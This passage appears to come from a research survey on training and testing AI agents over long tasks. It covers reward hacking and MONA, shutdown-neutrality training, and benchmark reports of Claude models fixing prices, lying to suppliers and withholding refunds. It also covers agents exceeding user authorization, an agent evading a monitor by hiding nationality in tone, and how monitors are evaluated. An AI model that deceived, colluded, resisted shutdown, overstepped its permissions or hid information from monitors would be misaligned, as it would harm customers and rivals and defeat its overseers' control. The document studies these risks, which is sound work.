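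Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can write ten trivial tests or ten thorough ones, all correct, and earns a reward of 1 for the tests either way. It then earns a reward equal to the fraction of tests its program passes, which is 1 for the trivial tests and 0.6 for the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total reward is 2 rather than 1.6. MONA leaves out the program's reward when it scores the tests, so both sets score 1 and the agent gains nothing by making the tests easy. If the overseer foresees that thorough tests lead to better programs, MONA will favour the thorough tests.

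Farquhar and colleagues tried this task and two others, giving both methods the same rewards.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Trivial tests, high reward and poor programs | Lower reward and better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the new text | Hidden clues to nationality in the text | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
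| Push one of two boxes into a hole watched by a camera | One box blocked the camera so that the agent could score with both | One box in the hole |

Both language tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to make much difference. They measured the quality of the programs with separate tests the model hadn't written. They ran the training ten times with each method. The instruction makes the setting artificial, but both methods used it, so it can't explain the difference between them.

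### Clues in an innocent summary

The loan task is the most relevant to monitoring. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent could therefore do much better by using nationality, which the rules forbade. A second model read everything the agent wrote and penalised any mention of nationality.

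The agent with ordinary training soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote that her debt was very low relative to her income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. A reviewer who read only one of these summaries might see nothing wrong with it.

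Farquhar and colleagues found the clues by changing nationalities and checking whether the decisions changed, the same kind of test as the one for the scheduling assistant. The MONA agent's decisions stayed much the same, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

The penalty may not have taught the agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid it, probably because the original model already tended not to mention it. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to evade a monitor of this kind, but not that monitoring caused the evasion.

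### The price of short-sightedness

A MONA agent won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have given it a low score, and a MONA agent would have learned to avoid it.

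In the box-pushing task, the loss depended on the accuracy of the overseer's forecasts. With perfect forecasts, an agent that looked only one step ahead put one box in the hole as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts, the agent had to optimise over more steps to finish the task. Optimising over too many steps led it to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons produced good behaviour, but developers would have to find one without knowing in advance which tricks a longer horizon allows.

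In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended monitoring for reward hacking first. They proposed using MONA when people can no longer evaluate a system's strategies, or when even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't cause unacceptable harm. The agent also has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step, because approval is part of its reward.

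MONA would help only partly with the office agent's server move, which put a job out of the stop button's reach. It gives the agent no reason to move the job in order to disable the button, because later rewards don't count. But a manager who knows only that the new server is faster may approve the move, and then the button will no longer stop the job. Similarly, in the club treasurer's case, an overseer who considers each key and login separately may predict a good outcome for each one.

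### When approval depends on results

Checking the overseer's forecasts against real results can bring the original problem back. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision after each rewritten application and used the outcome as the approval score. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text, and the fixed model responded to it.

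This result is their main objection to hindsight feedback of the kind Liang and colleagues use. The two experiments are compatible, because the outcome in the shop revealed a harm that the customer cared about, while the outcome in the loan task rewarded the use of forbidden information. Hindsight helps when the outcome is a better guide than the forecast to what people want, and it does damage when someone can reach a good outcome by unacceptable means.

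Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing the approval score, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer scores a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Still misses plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
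| Uses a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without warning that the method is unwanted |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a harmful plan |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Restores most of the incentives of ordinary training |

The loan task shows the weakness of a prediction market. A trader who noticed the hidden clues would correctly predict a high reward and bet on it. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it would earn that reward.

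### A reward that spans several runs

Some properties can't be trained by scoring steps or complete runs separately. Thornley's proposal for shutdownable agents requires an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs. Suppose the agent chooses a long run with probability p, and the two lengths earn rewards R_long and R_short. Its expected reward is

p · R_long + (1 − p) · R_short.

The best p is 1 if R_long is larger and 0 if R_short is larger. If they are equal, every p gives the same reward, so an agent that always chooses the long run does as well as one that tosses a coin. Therefore, no reward that scores each run separately can make the coin toss the only best policy.

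Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, solve this by making the reward for one run depend on earlier runs. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that makes a game last longer. A coin of value c in game i earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

- N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length in the series.
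- k is the number of available lengths, so (i − 1)/k is how often each length would have come up if the agent had spread its choices evenly.
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1. It lowers the reward for a length that has come up too often and raises it for one that has come up too rarely.
- m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length, so a long run earns no extra reward for containing more coins.

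They call the method DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". Here is what it pays over 32 games with two lengths and λ = 0.9, if the agent always collects everything it can:

| How the agent chooses | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always the long run | 15.9 |
| A fair coin toss each time | 32.7 |
| Long and short in turn | 32.9 |

The reward for an agent that always chooses the long run falls from 1 in the first game to about 0.2 in the last. An agent that chooses by coin toss earns twice as much overall. Alternating between long and short runs earns slightly more still, but it isn't random, so the trainers prevent the agent from seeing or remembering its earlier choices, which makes alternating impossible. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is then to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible in each.

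### Results with neutral agents

Thornley and colleagues first tested the method on very simple agents, training each in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 whose designs they hadn't seen. The agents scored about 0.75 on neutrality with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. With two run lengths, a score of 0.75 means choosing one of them about 79% of the time, which is far from an even split.

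They also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the other agents from memorising those grids. This measure leaves out the coins lost by not choosing the longer run, and Thorstad objects to that loss.

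A later version of the work used two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on 2,048 written choices between short and long runs, both scored above 0.99 on neutrality. Cullen and colleagues then tested whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown. One option raised the expected score by making a long run more likely, but lowered the score for runs of each length. The kind of agent Thornley describes would always refuse this option.

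| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of delaying shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which delaying was the most likely choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

A model that delays shutdown with a probability of 30% will do so often if it faces the choice repeatedly, so the second row is less of a success than it looks. Llama also learned to avoid delaying shutdown more broadly than intended, and was reluctant to do so even when it would have improved the score for every run length. Qwen behaved more as the theory predicts in such cases.

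The models answered multiple-choice questions that spelled out the possible scores. The results are good evidence that the training carries over from guaranteed outcomes to uncertain ones, but the models never had to discover a way to avoid shutdown while doing a long task. Neutrality about run length also doesn't stop an agent from creating sub-agents that would help it in runs of every length. One defence of the method, from the online discussion of the work, is that exact copies would also be neutral and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them.

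### Costs and incentives compared

The table compares the methods by the problems they leave to developers. The last column is partly an inference from how each score works.

| Method | How a step gets credit | What the labels require | What an agent may learn to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing single replies | The reply receives the whole score | Reading two replies | Please the rater now |
| Comparing clips | The fitted rewards divide it up | Watching two clips | Look promising when the clip ends |
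| Comparing conversations | A learned prediction divides it up | Reading two conversations | Use any strategy that improves the final verdict |
| Hindsight feedback | As for conversations, in the version with a reward model | Real or simulated outcomes | Cause harm that the outcome doesn't show |
| MONA | The overseer scores it directly | A forecast for every step | Persuade the overseer about this step |
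| DReST | The reward depends on the length of the run and of earlier runs | A record of lengths and many repeated runs | Ignore how its actions affect its run length |

Comparing a thousand pairs of ten-turn conversations produces a thousand verdicts, but the raters have to read 20,000 turns. Scoring every turn in the same conversations takes 20,000 judgements, and MONA's judgements also require foresight. AI judges reduce the human work in both cases, but the agent then learns to satisfy the judge even where the judge is mistaken. DReST doesn't need a judge to assess run length because a computer can count the steps. It does repeat each task 32 times, though this didn't noticeably slow learning in the grid experiments.

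For conduct that develops over a task, the choice of method depends on whether it is easier to fool the overseer or to fake the final result. An overseer who understands each step of a payment may do well with MONA. A customer who can't check a chatbot's claims is better off giving feedback after she has opened the box. Neither method has been tested much on slow accumulation. Farquhar and colleagues' language tasks had two steps each, and Shani and colleagues' conversations lasted about ten turns, whereas the treasurer may need a year to collect her keys.

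## Tests of agents over long simulated tasks

Some patterns of misbehavior may take a year to develop, but researchers can simulate a year much faster and without harming a real organization. They build an artificial shop or office, give an agent a job there and record what it does. They can also check the agent's claims against the facts of the simulated world, such as whether a supplier actually offered a lower price.

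### Points and harm in text games

Alexander Pan and co-authors introduced an early test of this kind, MACHIAVELLI, in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). It uses 134 text games with more than half a million scenes. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. It earns points for reaching goals in the story. A language model labelled the scenes for harms such as deception and injury, and for gains in power.

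Pan and co-authors add up these labels along the path the agent takes, so the total reflects many small harms as well as a single large one. They then compare the total with that of an agent that picks actions at random, because some stories make harm hard to avoid. If the random agent deceives people eight times in a game and another agent does so twelve times, the second agent scores 150% of the random level.

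In tests that used games, agents faced some tension between earning points and behaving well. Telling language models to act morally reduced the harm they did but also lowered their scores somewhat. However, the games' writers wrote every option in advance, so an agent couldn't find a way to gain power that they hadn't thought of.

### A simulated year of business

Later tests give agents more freedom. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is simple, but performance often got worse over long runs.

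Andon Labs, the company that created the test, has since made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version. A run lasts a simulated year and covers many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, some deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

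By August 2026 the record was $11,182, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this figure to a competitive version of the test, but TechFeed reports it for an agent running a machine without rivals. The record is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn.

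The agent's job is to earn money, so a high balance doesn't show resource acquisition in the sense that matters for safety. The concern is how the agent earns the money and whether it gains power over others that the job doesn't require. Most of the evidence about this comes from Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, where several agents run vending machines at the same location.

Andon Labs has reported misconduct by several Claude models on Vending-Bench. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* adds that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and did not engage in the other misconduct.

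The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a lower offer from a competing distributor, and planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Opus 5 also started selling wholesale without being instructed to. According to TechFeed, it offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

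An agent that sells stock to a rival at a bulk discount can influence what the rival charges once the rival depends on it for stock. The discount itself looks generous, and the rival may be glad to accept it. Of the behaviors in these tests, this is the closest to the example of the treasurer's keys.

### What the accounts add to the messages

A reviewer who read only the agents' emails would have missed much of this conduct. The table shows what else the reviewer would need. The last column is an inference from the published descriptions.

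| Conduct | What the agent's message shows | Evidence needed to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought only from them | A loyal customer asking for a discount | Orders from other suppliers |
| Opus 4.6 quoted competitors' prices that it had invented | Ordinary haggling | The full record of quotes it had received |
| Opus 4.6 denied sending rivals to expensive suppliers | A denial | Its emails from several months earlier |
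| Opus 5 ignored requests for refunds | Nothing, because it sent no reply | The complaints and the payments |
| Opus 5 abandoned a truce and hid this from its partner for a week | An agreement | Prices and messages during that week |
| Fable 5 proposed fixing prices | The proposal | The message is enough |

According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had in fact ordered from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

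To prove that an agent invented a quote, a reviewer needs a complete record of the agent's communications, which a simulation provides. In a real company, the quote might have come in an unrecorded phone call.

Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs in the Arena, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, TechRepublic reports. These totals also depend on how much each agent sold and how many customers had a valid complaint, so the gap alone doesn't measure how often either agent withheld money it owed. Opus 5's written reasoning in one run is better evidence of a deliberate choice. It concluded that ignoring customers' emails would save money and tokens, and that there was no clear penalty.

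Fable 5's reasoning also shows why a reviewer needs to read more than one passage. Early in one run, the model ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A reviewer who saw only the later passage might think the model was unsure of the rules.

Fable 5 started every cartel in the five Arena runs that Andon Labs reported. In 24 further simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. However, Andon Labs found that the share of Fable 5's emails that tried to coordinate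 was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

### Pressure and fading instructions

In Vending-Bench, which wasn't designed to measure deception, agents lied while pursuing profit. *Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions* (2025) describes a test designed to measure it. One model carries out a series of connected tasks while another supervises it, gives feedback and updates its level of trust in the first model. The researchers introduce events that put the working model under pressure. A separate auditor then reads the full trajectory and identifies when and how the model deceived its supervisor.

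Deception varied across the 11 models, became more common under greater pressure and reduced the supervisor's trust. The auditor distinguished falsification from concealment and from vague answers. Both the supervisor and the auditor were language models, so the test did not measure a person's trust.

An agent can also depart from its instructions without deceiving anyone. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and co-authors gave agents a goal at the start of a task and then exposed them to competing goals. Every model drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context.

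On that explanation, if the office agent has moved fifty files without asking, it may move the next one because the record contains fifty examples of doing so, even though the instructions at the top of the record require permission. A reviewer who compared each action only with the last few would see consistent behaviour, so someone has to keep comparing the actions with the original instructions.

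### Going beyond the user's permission

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exceeding authority from causing harm. In its example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. She has lost nothing important, but she asked only for suggestions.

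They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped and turned them into 286 test tasks, most of them variations on the originals. Each task has three parts:

- The instruction is the user's request in ordinary language.
- The completion criteria describe what counts as finishing the job. Meeting one of them is enough.
- The out-of-authorization actions are specific things the user didn't permit. Doing any one of them counts as overstepping.

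The test environment leaves the forbidden actions technically possible, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to. It also leaves a permitted way to finish the task, so the agent never needs to take a forbidden action. The agent isn't told when it has met a completion criterion, and the run continues until it stops or reaches a limit, so the testers can see what it does after the work is complete. A simulated user answers questions but doesn't volunteer which actions are forbidden.

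Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each with low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs an agent's loop and connects it to its tools). They ran each task once in each of the 24 combinations, which gave 6,864 trajectories. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations.

Agents overstepped both in runs where they completed the task and in runs where they failed. Of the 6,327 trajectories in which the agent completed its task, 1,209 also contained an overstep. In one failed run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace. The model searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

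Other comparisons narrow down the causes. The rows on harm and pressure use matched pairs of tasks.

| Comparison | Rate of overstepping |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Forbidden action does direct harm or does not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instruction or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

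The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps could easily be due to chance. The difference between malicious and ordinary pressure is much less likely to be due to chance, and it means that defending agents against attackers would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

The link with asking is less clear. It remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, but agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to notice. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, while a busy person might approve one. Asking could still be a useful habit, and it is the one that discounted rewards can train agents to drop.

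Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. This claim is too strong, because they built every task around a known way of overstepping and added pressure towards it. Agents may overstep less often on everyday tasks. The figure could also be too low for the tasks tested, since the judge looked only for the oversteps listed for each task.

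### Correct results by improper routes

Agents can also leak data without an attacker. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and processing refunds. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports that no agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents often finished the work but opened records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong people.

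The institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether the agent put any API keys, which work like passwords for software, in an email. A language model answered many of these questions from the trajectory. To check an email, it read the text the agent passed to the email tool rather than the agent's later account of what it had sent. This would catch the office agent if it leaked tulip-44 and then reported only that it had sent the update. Baek, Noh and colleagues found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they had done.

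The institutes' scoring also deals with agents that look safe because they fail early. Suppose a task has ten safety questions. One agent gives up before sending any email, so only two questions apply, and it passes both. Another finishes the job and passes nine out of ten. The first scores 100% and the second 90%, although the first never faced most of the risks. Because the scores leave out questions that never became relevant, the institutes also report how many there were.

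In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues make a similar point about whole systems, some with several agents that divide up the work. A system can return a correct and harmless answer after opening files it had no permission to use, or after passing one agent's private information to another. In 210 tasks, they found that completing the task was not associated with safe conduct. Most violations involved access to resources or the transfer of information between agents, which a check of the final answer would not reveal.

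### Horizon, score and baseline

Liu, Guo and colleagues also found that violations accumulate as trajectories get longer. This can happen even if agents behave no worse later on. If every step has an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. To find out whether behavior gets worse, a tester has to compare the violation rate per step early and late in the run, with similar opportunities for violations at both stages.

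Longer tests are still needed to observe conduct that develops over time. Zhang and colleagues gave agents five minutes for each task and acknowledge that such tasks don't represent long-term delegation. Their results help show whether an agent will overstep once, but reveal little about whether it would collect one extra permission a week. Vending-Bench 2 lasts long enough, but its main score is the final balance, so an agent can gain as much by inventing a quote as by bargaining honestly. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and adds measures of how they operate each site.

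Scoring only the path is also incomplete, because an agent can report a booking or cancellation that never went through. A test of resource acquisition therefore needs the rental log, the final list of servers and any working keys.

The test also needs a baseline for how much access the job required. MACHIAVELLI's random agent can show that some harm is common in a story, but a random agent in an office would be a poor baseline because it might never finish the job. A tester could instead repeat the job while removing access one item at a time. If the agent can still do the job equally well and on time with three files, it didn't need the fourth. This would give the minimum access that agent needs for that job. A reasonable limit would have to be somewhat higher, to allow for honest mistakes about which files are relevant.

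### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

At 95% confidence, 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent given 10,000 such tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. Vending-Bench 2 bases each score on five runs, and five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

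These figures apply to the tasks and conditions tested. Santos-Grueiro's argument about finite tests shows that repeating the same test can't reveal a policy that behaves differently only outside that test.

Testers also have to choose between running more tasks and repeating each task more times. With one run per task, a failure rate of 20% could mean that every task fails a fifth of the time or that a fifth of the tasks always fail. With three runs per task, about 49% of tasks would fail at least once in the first case (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488), compared with 20% in the second. The remedy depends on which case holds, because a developer can block tasks that always fail but has to supervise every task if any of them might fail.

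Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations. Agents finished the task without overstepping in 75.7% of these runs, compared with 74.6% for the same tasks in the main experiment. The average is therefore stable, although different tasks could have failed each time.

### Searching for rare trajectories

Running an agent repeatedly mostly shows its typical behaviour. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching through the agent's possible trajectories instead. Their program, BOA, uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token.

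The search treats the possibilities as a branching tree:

1. The program extends the agent's text by a few tokens at a time and keeps several possible continuations.
2. Another model judges how safe each continuation looks. The search covers a range of branches at first, then gives priority to those that seem most likely to turn out unsafe.
3. When a branch contains a valid tool call, the program carries it out in the simulated environment and continues from the result.
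4. It drops branches whose probability falls below a threshold.

The threshold for a trajectory of n tokens is τ(n) = ε · L(n). L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens in the agent's own trajectories, and the tester chooses ε, a small number. The threshold has to shrink with length because every added token makes a particular trajectory less likely. The *safety score* is

S = (total probability of safe trajectories above the threshold) / (total probability of all trajectories above the threshold).

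Suppose the office agent can write three emails of equal length. Two are safe, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, and one leaks the password, with a probability of 0.02. The average probability is 0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02² = 0.8168. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is 0.008, so the search includes all three emails and S is 0.98. If ε is 0.05, the threshold is 0.041, so the search excludes the leak and S is 1. A few ordinary runs would probably miss the leak, but a search with the lower threshold could find it by following each branch once.

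A perfect score therefore means only that the program found nothing unsafe above the threshold. It rules out unsafe behavior there only if the program had time to search everything above the threshold. The threshold also applies to each wording separately. If the agent could phrase the leak in a thousand equally likely ways, each with a probability of 0.00002, the search would miss them all even though the total risk would be 2%.

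Lin and colleagues tried the method on 72 tasks with four older open models and allowed ten minutes for each task. The method found unsafe trajectories that ordinary test runs had missed. It requires access to the model's probabilities and an environment that can return to an earlier point, so it can't be used on many commercial agents or in any test that sends real messages.

Slow accumulation is hard to find with this kind of search because the judge directs the program towards branches that already look unsafe, and the treasurer's first key looks harmless. A judge could compare each branch with the starting point, as a good power-seeking monitor would, but a simulated year would still have far too many branches to cover.

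### Artificial settings and recognised tests

Agents in Vending-Bench Arena have instructions to make more money than their rivals, and complaints to management receive only an automated reply. One could object that bluffing in such a game is no more dishonest than bluffing in poker. Fable 5 sometimes reasoned this way, and considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

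The setting affects the results. TechFeed reports that, five days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic had found less deceptive behaviour in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes "no new concerning alignment properties". Anthropic's and Andon Labs' findings can both be accurate, because a model may behave well in standard audits and badly in a contest for profit. Earlier Claude models had also invented quotes and fixed prices, so these behaviours weren't new.

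Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has established that models can tell a simulation from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. OpenAI's rule that a model should treat side effects as real supports his reply, since an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can harm real customers. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to the tests of authority and leakage, because their tasks come from reported cases or common office work and don't reward the agent for beating anyone. Andon Labs also watches for power-seeking and deception in real vending machines, and had seven in operation by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

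A model that recognises a test could bias the results in either direction. It might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model may also behave worse because it thinks researchers want to see interesting misconduct.

Baek, Li and colleagues told models that they were serving real users, then asked whether the conversation was a test. The models still said yes between 15% and 55% of the time, and more often when the text read like a researcher's. They argue that a model that hid bad intentions during tests should behave well whenever it suspects one, yet models with these suspicions still misbehave. However, the question itself may have made the models suspicious, since ordinary users rarely ask it. Baek, Li and colleagues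 also acknowledge that a scheming model might not act on every suspicion.

Testers can reduce the problem by making environments more realistic. The Singapore and Korea team gave its simulated systems plausible dates and file paths and filled them with irrelevant records, but some agents still behaved as though they were in a simulation. Testers can also run the same task with stronger and weaker signs that it is a test and compare the results. If an agent withholds refunds only when the customers look artificial, testers can infer less from the result about how it would treat real customers.

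### Mistakes that look like intentions

An agent that breaks a promise after several simulated months may simply have forgotten it. In the original Vending-Bench, every model had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions, according to Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark*. These failures were not clearly connected to when the model's context filled up, and the agents had note-taking tools, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

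Newer agents also compress older parts of their record into summaries. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did this more than twice as often at its highest reasoning effort, because its reasoning used so many tokens. If a summary leaves out a promised refund, the agent may fail to pay it without intending to cheat.

A reviewer can check whether an agent's mistakes tend to favour it. If 18 of 20 accounting errors are to its advantage, forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, since errors that were equally likely to fall either way would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 5,000 times. Forgetting a refund always saves money, though, so for a fair comparison a tester should also count lapses that lose the agent money, such as forgetting to restock a popular drink.

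Opus 4.6's own notes may show that it withheld refunds deliberately. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. An agent that had merely lost track of its customers' complaints would have had no such saving to report.

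## Tests of monitors on recorded trajectories

After a simulated year of business, a tester can read through the log and find a heading like "Refund Avoidance". A monitor has to find such evidence among thousands of routine steps, preferably in time to stop the agent. Researchers test how well monitors do this by running them on trajectories already labeled safe or unsafe.

The two most important rates are the *detection rate*, which is the share of unsafe trajectories that the monitor flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of safe trajectories that it flags. A monitor that flags everything scores 100% on both. Many papers instead report an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged trajectories that are unsafe, so readers have to work out the false-alarm rate themselves.

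Monitors follow five main designs, and some systems combine them:

| Design | What it uses for each decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each step | The current step, sometimes with the last few | Misses harm that depends on earlier steps |
| Judging the whole record | The complete trajectory | Gives its verdict after the agent has finished |
| Carrying a running summary | A short memory, updated at every step | May drop a detail before its importance is clear |
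| Predicting later violations | The history so far and statistics from earlier runs | May predict from the type of task, not the agent's conduct |
| Reading internal states | The activations inside a model as it processes the record | People can't easily check the reasons for an alarm |

### What the history adds

One of the cleanest comparisons uses the dataset from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,000 trajectories averaging nine turns, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. A language model wrote each one from a plan that specified the risk, where it would enter and what harm would follow, so every trajectory came with a label. Five people then reviewed the whole set and changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels.

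In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a monitor on this dataset. The monitor reads the activations of a second model, the observer, which processes the agent's record. After each step, a small network turns these activations into a risk score, taking into account how they have changed since the start. For comparison, the team built a version that scores each step independently and combines the highest scores.

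The published percentages imply that the independent version caught 61 of 99 unsafe test trajectories and wrongly flagged 8 of 101 safe ones, while the version that followed the sequence caught 91 and wrongly flagged 21. Some of the extra detections came from raising more alarms, but accuracy was also higher, at 85.5% compared with 77%. History may help more than this comparison shows, because the observer's activations at a single step can already reflect earlier steps.

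Showing a judge a little more of the record doesn't always help. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared four monitors on 72 test trajectories, using Claude Haiku as the judge:

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of risky tools | 17 of 38 | 19 of 34 |
| Judge that sees the current step | 20 of 38 | 13 of 34 |
| Judge that also sees the three latest actions | 22 of 38 | 16 of 34 |
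| Prediction from a running summary | 36 of 38 | 4 of 34 |

The last monitor, SafetyDrift, sorts its summary into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents in 285 training trajectories moved from each level to each other level in one step. These frequencies form a matrix P, and the chance of going from level i to a violation within h steps is the corresponding entry of P^h. From "mild", for example, an agent stays put 74% of the time, moves up to "elevated" 13% of the time and goes straight to a violation 13% of the time. From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore

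0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24,

and it reaches 46% within five. SafetyDrift uses a separate matrix for each of four types of task and raises an alarm when the predicted risk passes a threshold. It caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%.

SafetyDrift's results are weaker evidence for the value of history than they appear, because SafetyDrift is given the type of task in advance, and the type alone predicts most violations. Across the full dataset, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 other tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent acted would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe trajectories (12%).

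The labels also favour SafetyDrift because it classifies steps in much the same way as they were labelled, with fixed rules for 85% of the steps and Claude Haiku for the rest. Those rules ignore what an email says, so a judge that correctly allowed a harmless progress report would be marked wrong.

### Rare, delayed and combined evidence

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a separate project from TRACES, describe three obstacles to judging long records, with an example of each:

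- *Few relevant steps.* A long text consists mostly of ordinary medical guidance, and a few late passages reveal that the aim is to fake a fever.
- *Long gaps between cause and effect.* Someone is recruited early on and isolated in the middle, and the purpose becomes clear only from the final request.
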